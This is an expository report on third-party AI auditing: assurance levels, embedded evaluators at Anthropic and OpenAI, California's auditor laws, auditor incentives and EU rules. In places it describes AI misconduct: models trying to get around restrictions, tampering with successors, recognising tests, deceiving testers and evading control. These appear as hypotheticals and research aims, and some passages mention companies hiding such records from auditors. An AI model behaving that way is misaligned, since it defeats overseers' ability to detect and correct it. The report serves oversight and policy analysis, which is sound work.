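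Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something much broader. Their auditor would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and would judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The work would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal or making costly mistakes
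- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
- social effects that emerge with use, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

The auditor would look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. Criminals can still get hold of a model that passes every test if the company stores it carelessly. A model can also do harm inside the company without ever reaching a customer.

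Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion and to treat the conclusion as expired once any of those assumptions stops being true. Matters that change slowly, such as how a company is run, would be reviewed periodically, while software would monitor those that change quickly.

The full report might go to the company's board and sometimes a regulator, while the public sees only a summary or a redacted version. Several of the authors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that now assess frontier developers, so they have a stake in the idea.

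### A smaller framework, for systems like the bank's

An audit on that scale makes little sense for a bank that rents a model. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework designed at Carnegie Mellon University that assessors could use in ordinary organisations.

They distinguish assurance from audit by focus, timing and purpose. In their terms, an audit concentrates on what a system produces, usually takes place after release, and looks for faults and breaches of rules. Assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life, and aims to improve it. They treat an audit as one large part of assurance. By these definitions, much of what Brundage and colleagues call an audit would be assurance, so a reader learns more from the list of what an assessor examined than from the report's title.

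The framework has four parts, which an assessor could use at the bank as follows.

1. **A responsibility matrix** sets out who should be doing what at each stage, from the decision to build the system through to monitoring. The assessor might find that nobody at the bank has the job of telling the assistant's team about new fees.
2. **An interview protocol** contains questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and people the system affects. Call-centre staff might mention that they correct the assistant's fee answers several times a day.
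3. **A maturity matrix** is a rubric of good practice for each stage. The assessor uses it to grade both the bank's process and the results, drawing on evidence such as data and test records.
4. **A report template**, based on those in business accounting, includes recommendations for repairs.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a tool that tags documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They found early evidence that the framework is sound, works in different kinds of organisation and reveals problems specific to each system. They also learned that assessors need some freedom in how they apply it, and that timing matters, since faults are usually cheaper to fix before the system is finished.

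The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is thin. They ran both pilots themselves, and the interviews captured experts' opinions of the framework rather than their results from using it. Two assessors might give the same bank different grades. Neither pilot involved a chatbot that holds open-ended conversations with customers. The framework also doesn't establish that a better process leads to a better system.

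Kim and colleagues also define a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, this definition would include an employee in the bank's internal audit department, whom ISO/IEC would class as a first party.

### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit supports.

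| Level | What the auditor relies on and covers | Can companies do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and can speak mainly about a particular system | Yes. It was the best existing practice in January 2026, and the authors want it as the baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and takes a wider view of risks across the company | The authors want it soon for the most advanced developers |
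| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted, and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Can also rule out deception serious enough to matter | Not yet |

Audits have more than one level of assurance because a developer might deceive the auditor. Suppose a developer claims that it recorded every task its models carried out inside the company last year, and that only harmless problems occurred. But 50 of its 100,000 records show a model trying to get around its restrictions.

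If the company chooses which 3,000 records the auditor reads, it can leave out all 50. The auditor might still catch an honest mistake, or a claim that the company's own documents contradict. If the auditor instead draws 3,000 records at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 50 is about 78% (1 − 0.97⁵⁰).

Random sampling doesn't help if someone deleted the 50 records first. To detect the deletion, the auditor needs a second source that the same person couldn't easily alter. For example, the auditor could compare the list of tasks with the use of the company's chips. If the listed tasks account for only 92% of the computing, the company has to explain the rest. A careful conspirator could falsify both, and an auditor at AAL-4 would have to rule that out too. Nobody can do this yet for a company with thousands of staff and an enormous number of chips.

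### What each kind of access shows

Different kinds of access can provide different evidence, so an assessor who has a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can know less about an incident than one who has only the logs.

| Access | What an assessor can learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released system responds to the assessor's prompts | Whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter |
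| Model without its filters, with its raw reasoning | More of what the model can do, and some signs that it has noticed a test | Abilities that only further training would bring out |
| Weights, or permission to train the model | Whether training recovers hidden abilities, and what happens inside the model as it works | How employees use the model, and with what tools |
| Logs of training and use | What the model actually did, including when nobody was testing it | Anything the company didn't record |
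| Policies, decisions and computing records | What the company promised, who approved a release, and what they knew | Whether staff follow the policies |
| Interviews with staff | How people made a decision, and which records to ask for next | What staff don't know or won't say |

Logs are particularly useful, as Anthropic's search of its old test records showed.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models pursue hidden aims, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders can no longer assess a model's risks adequately by testing the finished model shortly before release. It gives three reasons. First, a misaligned model could start running without permission inside the company, or tamper with its successor, long before its public release. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers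 every use and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested.

The argument served Apollo's interests, because Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a developer. But the break-in at Hugging Face supports the argument, since the models did the damage during development.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive this access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports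 that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic also supplies equipment and workspace.

Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face.

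METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on computing, headcount, benchmark results and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

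METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The range is wide even though METR had extensive access, because an auditor can establish what a company knows but not what nobody knows. METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

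Although Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, METR had the right to tell readers that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions need not be so heavy. In February and March 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

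An assessor who has seen the full text can at least judge the redactions on the public's behalf. METR did this in 2025, when it received both versions of Anthropic's pilot risk report and additional private evidence in writing and in conversation. Its March review of another sabotage report judged the redactions by set criteria, including their scope and whether the company's stated reasons for them were good (METR, 2026). Readers still have to trust METR, but this is easier than trusting a company's own judgment about which redacted information matters.

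Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The point about authority seems right regardless of one's view of METR's staff, because a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. Anthropic later announced detailed terms that include a promise not to veto reports, but that promise doesn't give METR the power to order a change.

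### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-level access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each assesses an agreed part of OpenAI's work on alignment, safeguards or monitoring. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

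NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for setting up the programme voluntarily, but agrees that the access falls short. Transluce, one of the assessors, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

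| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | The company's risk assessments | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits | A handful of models with raw reasoning, and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
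| What it can tell the public | Its findings, after any required redactions | Its findings, and the conditions and limits of its work | Its findings on released models, after any redactions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will also study whether training rewards this kind of subversion and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

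Transluce has disclosed the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work. It must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This reveals none of OpenAI's secrets and helps readers a great deal, because a finding of "no deception" means less if the assessor never saw the logs it wanted.

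The most important restriction concerns models that OpenAI uses internally but hasn't released. Transluce will examine at least one but isn't allowed to publish results about it. If it found that an internal model was deceiving its testers, it could tell OpenAI's executives and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which gets the complete report. It couldn't tell the public, even though Apollo's argument implies that these models can pose some of the gravest risks.

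A short delay before publication can be sensible, for example if a report describes a flaw that attackers could use before OpenAI fixes it. A longer delay could keep a bad finding from the public until after a release. Assessors could guard against this by agreeing on a maximum delay at the start and publishing the date they finished.

Transluce plans to document its working conditions with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 can't deal with the pressure that comes from hoping to be invited back. The objection applies here because Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so an assessor could worry about losing that work even if OpenAI makes no threats.

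### Can anyone tell the levels apart?

These arrangements are hard to place on the AAL scale. METR's study of research speed involved interviews and a great deal of private data, which suggests AAL-2, but it addressed only one question, and AAL-2 calls for a wider view of risks across the company. In October METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment, working only from Anthropic's own report, which looks like AAL-1. Saying that Anthropic had "AAL-2 assurance" would therefore be wrong for the misalignment review and doubtful for the research speed study.

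Transluce's pilot has a similar problem. Its staff can read raw reasoning that few outsiders see, but they examine only part of OpenAI's testing and must ask the company for anything more. A single number can't show how deep an auditor's access is, how much the audit covers and how far it relies on the company, because these can vary separately.

The ends of the scale are clearer than the boundary between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An assessor who reads a file that the company prepared is not at AAL-4, but telling AAL-1 from AAL-2 depends on comparisons such as "greater" access and "less" reliance. Brundage and colleagues also identified AAL-1 with the best practice of January 2026, and practice has changed since then. Having two audit teams grade the same piece of work separately would show whether the scale is ready for use in a contract or a law.

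Until someone tries this, a level should apply to a single claim rather than to a company. For example, METR might report AAL-2 for its finding on research speed, and list the evidence it checked and the evidence it took on trust. This would be a small change, since Brundage and colleagues already want each report to give its scope and reasoning as well as its level, and it would make the level harder to use in an advertisement.

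### Whom the assessments help

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

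The embedded assessors address the first of these dangers fairly well. Apollo will look at training and internal use, which earlier outside tests mostly missed, and METR has studied whether AI is speeding up AI development. The ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal models weakens Transluce's work here, though the board committee can still act on what it learns.

Outside audits cover everyday harms less well. OpenAI's four pilots concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They may well miss someone who has become dependent on a chatbot, or who gets worse advice because of a foreign-sounding name. Brundage and colleagues included addiction and self-harm in their scope, so a frontier audit could fill part of this gap. For unequal treatment, assessing each product where people use it, as Kim and colleagues propose, would probably work better, because a bank's customers differ from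 an employer's job applicants.

Whether the arrangements protect companies more than people depends on what happens after a bad finding. METR's October review of the misalignment argument contained criticism that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which is good evidence that an assessor can work closely with a company and still embarrass it. But both companies can cite their assessors as proof of responsibility before any report appears. If an assessor finds something alarming, it can warn the company and publish what the redactions allow, but it can't stop a release.

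## Who may act as an auditor, and who pays

As of December 2026, anyone in California can set up as an AI auditor. Before hiring one, the bank would have to find out whether the firm knows enough to do the audit, whether it has ties to the bank or the developer, and whether its income depends on pleasing them. A problem with any one of these can make the auditor's report worthless.

- **Competence.** An accounting firm with no ties to the bank confirms that the assistant passed its fee test. Nobody at the firm notices that the bank's staff had used the same questions to adjust the assistant's instructions, so the score is too high.
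- **Independence.** A regulator pays a consultancy to audit the assistant. The consultancy knows the system very well because it wrote the instructions, and a bad report would criticise its own work.
- **Payment.** A skilled firm with no other ties finds that the assistant gets 1.3% of fees wrong, above the bank's limit of 1%. The bank is the firm's largest client and will choose next year's auditor in a month. The firm is tempted to reclassify some of the wrong answers as merely incomplete.

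### What an auditor has to know

The practitioners and experts Groves and colleagues interviewed for *Going pro?* agreed that AI auditing takes technical skills such as statistics, knowledge of the relevant law, and an understanding of how companies manage risk. Few people know all three well, so the interviewees preferred a team of specialists to one generalist. The specialists must also understand each other. At the bank, a lawyer would know that the assistant mustn't mislead customers about fees, and a statistician would know how to estimate its error rate. They would have to decide together which answers count as misleading, because the error rate depends on that decision.

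The skills an auditor needs also depend on the system. One interviewee considered the methods for evaluating agents "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. A firm that is good at checking answers about fees may therefore lack the skills to test the tool that freezes cards.

Groves and colleagues recommend certificates in separate tracks, such as technical testing, risk management and law, so that people can add specialisms over time. They give the example of toxicologists, who must recertify every five years. AI auditors would need to recertify more often, since hardly anyone was testing AI agents five years ago.

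### Four ways to build a profession

| Route | What someone checks | Who can work without it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Whether a firm is competent and impartial, judged against a published standard | Usually anyone | Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006, for firms that certify AI management systems |
| Personal certification | What an individual knows, usually through a course and an exam | Usually anyone | Certificates from the training bodies BABL AI and ForHumanity |
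| Registration | Who the auditor is, and what it discloses about its methods | Nobody, for the work the law covers | California's AB 1405, from 2029 |
| Licensing | Whether the auditor is competent, before it starts work | Nobody, for the work the law covers | The first version of Virginia's HB 797 |

Accreditation suits AI auditing because it can assess a whole team, but it needs a standard to assess the team against. Such standards are scarce, which is one reason the UK government's roadmap starts with individuals.

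One interviewee said that some certificates for individual auditors "actually imply some capability", but that it was hard to know which. Experienced auditors with plenty of clients have little reason to take an exam. If they don't take it, a certificate could become a sign that its holder is new to the work. The interviewees disagreed about who should issue certificates, and many suggested their own organisations.

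Registration is cheap and shows clients who they are dealing with, but it lets weak auditors in. Licensing can keep them out, but strict requirements may leave the work to a few large firms. One interviewee thought this had already happened with audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, where the "Big 4" accounting and consulting firms had largely taken the market.

However auditors earn their credential, someone has to be able to revoke it. Two interviewees wanted regulators to do this when professionals break the rules.

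### SB 813: the state picks out expert auditors

Under California's SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will assess audit firms that apply and designate those with proven expertise as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Designation is optional, and firms without it can still assess AI systems, although the Transparency Coalition, which supports the law, describes the scheme as licensing in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

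The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it must at least consider whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, and identify the metrics and methods for doing so
- employs or hires people with enough technical expertise
- manages its conflicts of interest, including financial ones
- is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it.

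An IVO can charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. The grounds it must consider include false statements in audit reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because an auditor holding several developers' secrets would attract thieves.

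Each IVO will report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that could affect its independence. It doesn't have to report what it found, or whether systems it judged safe later caused harm. The state may therefore learn little about which IVOs are good at their work.

SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an IVO, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements". The law also doesn't make an audit conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

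Earlier drafts were more ambitious. Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the January draft, describes a state commission on AI standards and safety. By July, when Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed the bill, the commission would have had seven members, including the attorney general, an academic and representatives of AI businesses and workers. It would have published a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard to identify systems that were substantially better than the law required. IVOs would have specialised in the advanced standard.

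The final law drops the commission and both kinds of standard. Instead, the agency will consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The commission would have set public criteria for judging AI systems, whereas the agency only has to set criteria for judging auditors. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could test the bank's assistant differently, reach opposite conclusions, and both keep their designations. The working groups will help identify standards, but the law doesn't require every IVO to use the same ones.

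### AB 1405: a register of auditors

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, requires some auditors to register. Its final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public registry. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows SB 53's rules on safety frameworks would probably have to register, but the bank's red team probably wouldn't.

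To register, an auditor pays a fee and states which laws it audits against, what certifications it holds and what procedure it follows. It must also explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. There is no exam. The law requires each audit team as a whole to have the right skills, but the agency doesn't have to check this before the team starts.

The rules on conflicts of interest are more specific.

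- An auditor can't take a job if it has a financial, business or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- It can't audit its own work. This rules out the consultancy that wrote the bank's instructions.
- Nobody working on an audit can seek or accept a job with the client while it lasts.
- Nobody can audit work that they had a significant part in as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.

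An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, auditors can seek a job with the client as soon as they sign the report. An auditor who plans to do this has a reason to be lenient with the client, even if neither side mentions a job during the audit.

An audit firm can't stop its employees from reporting its violations to the attorney general, the labor commissioner or the agency, or punish them for doing so. Anyone else can report misconduct through the agency's website. These protections don't cover a developer's employee who knows the developer misled the auditor.

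The auditor's report must list what the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access. This is valuable, but the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The law also doesn't give auditors a right to see anything.

Licensed accountants have an easier route, because the law treats them as meeting its requirements on independence and skills if they follow their profession's own standards. That is reasonable for independence, on which accountants already have detailed rules, but less convincing for skills. The accountants' code requires competence, but the state accountancy board, which would investigate complaints, may know little about testing AI agents.

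The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. The law sets no fines. Its enforcement procedure covers only registered auditors, so prosecutors would probably need another law to act against someone who sold audits without registering.

Registered auditors must show their registration number in advertisements for covered audits. The agency will state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but a customer who sees only the advertisement may take the number as a sign of approval. Many people already misunderstand AI certification. Groves and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before they reach the market.

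### Virginia studies a licence

Under Virginia's HB 797, as introduced in January 2026, the state's IT agency would have licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) with help from an advisory board, according to VPAP (2026), a website that tracks Virginia politics. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected that the bill would add complexity without clear evidence that it would better protect consumers.

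Legislators turned the bill into a study. Fathom (2026), which also sponsored SB 813, reports that it passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other. The act required Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The commission had to consider whether anyone can measure the risks, which standards already exist, what other states do and what a framework would cost. It had to examine licensing only if it recommended a framework.

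That order makes sense. Licensing excludes people from work, so the state needs a way to tell good auditors from bad ones before it issues licences.

Congress may regulate auditors first, through a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The bill would have a national centre license independent verification organisations (IVOs), set their conflict-of-interest rules and discipline them. It would also require large frontier developers to hire an IVO twice a year.

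### Too early, or overdue?

In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations objected to California regulating AI auditors, calling the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with too few standards, rules of conduct and resources. The Business Software Alliance made the same complaint in its letter *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It preferred impact assessments, in which companies examine the risks of their own systems. These are useful, but an outsider can't tell from them whether the company was honest.

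The second objection was that states would end up with conflicting rules. BSA (2026) said that California was putting "the cart before the horse" and should build on national and international standards. TechNet, another industry group, pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. The Chamber of Commerce also doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about AI in fields as different as healthcare, transport and finance.

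Supporters replied that waiting would make the problem worse. The Alliance for Secure AI told legislators that nobody had reliable standards for who was qualified to test advanced systems, and that the lack of standards would become harder to defend as the systems improved. It favored the commission because experts could update the commission's standards more easily than legislators could amend a statute.

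California legislators had repeatedly proposed compulsory AI audits and then dropped them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for auditors. AB 1405 now supplies part of one. The committee noticed a tension in the position of the Chamber's coalition, which said in its 2025 letter that it wanted auditors to be independent, bound by standards and answerable for misconduct, but opposed an earlier version of the bill. If audits had to wait for rules for auditors, and those rules had to wait for mature audits, both would be postponed indefinitely.

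The final laws also address much of the criticism. They drop the seven commissioners, delay the requirements until 2028 and 2029, and don't make any company buy an audit. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, and to accept reports that auditors prepared for similar purposes.

The worry about conflicting state rules is stronger. Neither law recognises another state's designation or registration, so an auditor could eventually need several. Groves and colleagues suggest that jurisdictions recognise each other's auditors, which would be easiest to arrange now, before each state has set up its own system and is reluctant to change it.

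### When the audited company pays

Both California laws let a company choose and pay its own auditor. SB 813's payment rule prevents a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but still lets it hire a different auditor the next year.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $50,000 a year from the bank and hopes to keep the contract for eight years, for a total of $400,000. If an honest but harsh report adds 50 percentage points to the chance of losing the contract, it costs the auditor $200,000 on average. If a softened report has a 2% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $5 million in other business, the softened report costs $100,000 on average. The auditor therefore expects to make more money by softening the report, even though the fee for this year's audit is the same either way.

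If inspections raised the chance of exposure to 5%, a dishonest auditor would lose $250,000 on average, and honesty would be more profitable. A contract for a single non-renewable term would also work because the auditor would have no future fees from the bank to protect.

Auditors have motives other than money. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted their work to do some good, but the researchers warn that such motives can weaken under pressure to satisfy clients. The Transparency Coalition argues that reputation will keep auditors honest because a single fraud can destroy an auditor, as Enron's destroyed Arthur Andersen. But Andersen had the same reputation to lose while it was approving Enron's accounts, and reputation works best as a safeguard when someone is likely to check the auditor's work.

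After Enron, Congress let companies keep paying their auditors, but under stricter rules. Besides creating the PCAOB, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor, barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audited, and required the lead audit partner to step down from the audit after five years. The bank could copy some of this by having its board's risk committee, rather than the assistant's project team, hire the auditor.

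Credit rating is a more worrying precedent. Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors used to buy the ratings, but since the 1970s the borrowers have mostly paid for them. Before the 2008 crash, a bank that was selling bonds backed by mortgages could ask several agencies how they would rate the bonds and hire the most generous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that got Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so the way agencies were paid wasn't the only cause.

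Auditing frontier AI looks more like rating mortgage bonds than auditing ordinary companies, because there are only a few potential clients. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can withstand losing one, but an assessor that upsets a frontier developer could lose a large part of its market.

### Who else could pay

Charging the people who rely on the results would remove this pressure, but it is hard to arrange because once one customer has bought a report on a model's safety, others can read it for free. Credit rating agencies that sold subscriptions to investors had the same problem when photocopying became cheap.

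One alternative is **pooled fees**, where developers would pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed pooled or government funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. The PCAOB already gets most of its money this way, from a fee on listed companies and brokers. But if each developer could choose its own auditor, auditors would still want to be chosen again, even if the fund paid them.

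**Assignment by a regulator** removes that incentive. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate new bonds of the kind that had failed. The final law required a study first, and the government never introduced the system.

The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues described a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

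The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of assignment. Its repeat measurements would also be harder to copy in some AI audits. A second auditor could easily repeat the bank's fee test, but nobody can yet measure a frontier model's misalignment as reliably as chimney smoke.

**Public funding** gives the government, rather than developers, the power to cut off an auditor's money. An auditor might then hesitate to criticise a company that ministers want to attract. Taxpayers would also pay for audits made necessary by developers, unless the government recovered the cost through a levy.

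Some assessors already work without a fee, as METR did at Anthropic. They still need the developer to grant them access, and losing it could hurt them as much as losing a fee.

For frontier developers, the strongest arrangement would therefore combine a levy, assignment of auditors by a regulator and a legal right of access. The regulator could choose from California's list of IVOs, but finding enough eligible firms will be difficult. If six firms are qualified and four have recently worked for the developer, only two remain. The bank has more auditors to choose from and less power over them, so it would probably be enough for its board to choose the auditor for a fixed term.

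## What laws and voluntary agreements require of developers

Illinois is the only American state that will require AI developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. Under most other rules, developers assess their own models, describe publicly how they do it, and answer to an official who may have no way to check what they report. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they must assess | What they publish | Who checks | From when |
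|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Anyone who places one on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risks, if the extra duties apply | A summary of the training data | The European Commission | August 2025, enforced since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Companies that sign | Systemic risks, including weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control | Summaries, where needed to deal with the risks | The Commission, and usually outside evaluators | August 2025 |
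| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring and lending | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements | An entry in an EU database, for most | Usually the provider itself | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks | A framework, and a report on each new model | The attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
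| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | State officials | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | As in California | The same, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted copy | A yearly independent auditor, and the attorney general | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Whether their own controls work | A roadmap for technical controls | An auditor each company chooses, and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 |

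### Which developers and which risks

The three state laws use practically the same thresholds, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nine times the EU's threshold for extra duties but just below the states' threshold. If the developer then uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the model crosses the states' threshold too, because the total includes later training.

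The most demanding requirements apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up that has raised billions but sells nothing could train an equally dangerous model and avoid most of these requirements. In Illinois, it would still have to publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents.

These laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The definition would not cover a chatbot that encouraged 1,000 people, in separate conversations, to harm themselves, or anything the bank's assistant is likely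 to do.

### The European Union: officials who can test the model

Under the AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do. A bank that builds on the model, for example, needs that last information to design its own tests. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

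The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it (including by red teaming), reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require the provider to hire an outside auditor.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes these general duties more specific. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show this in some other way. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

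Under that chapter, a company writes a general safety framework and then a report on each model. The model report covers the risks the company identified, its tests and safeguards, and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, so it works much like a safety case. The company must normally send the report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The Office may therefore first read the argument for a release on the day it happens, and doesn't have to approve it.

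The company must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless one of two exemptions applies.

- **A similarly safe or safer model.** The company can skip outside evaluation if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed. Among other things, the new model must not score meaningfully higher on relevant capability benchmarks or open up new routes to harm.
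- **A failed search.** The company can go ahead if it looked early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It then has to allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

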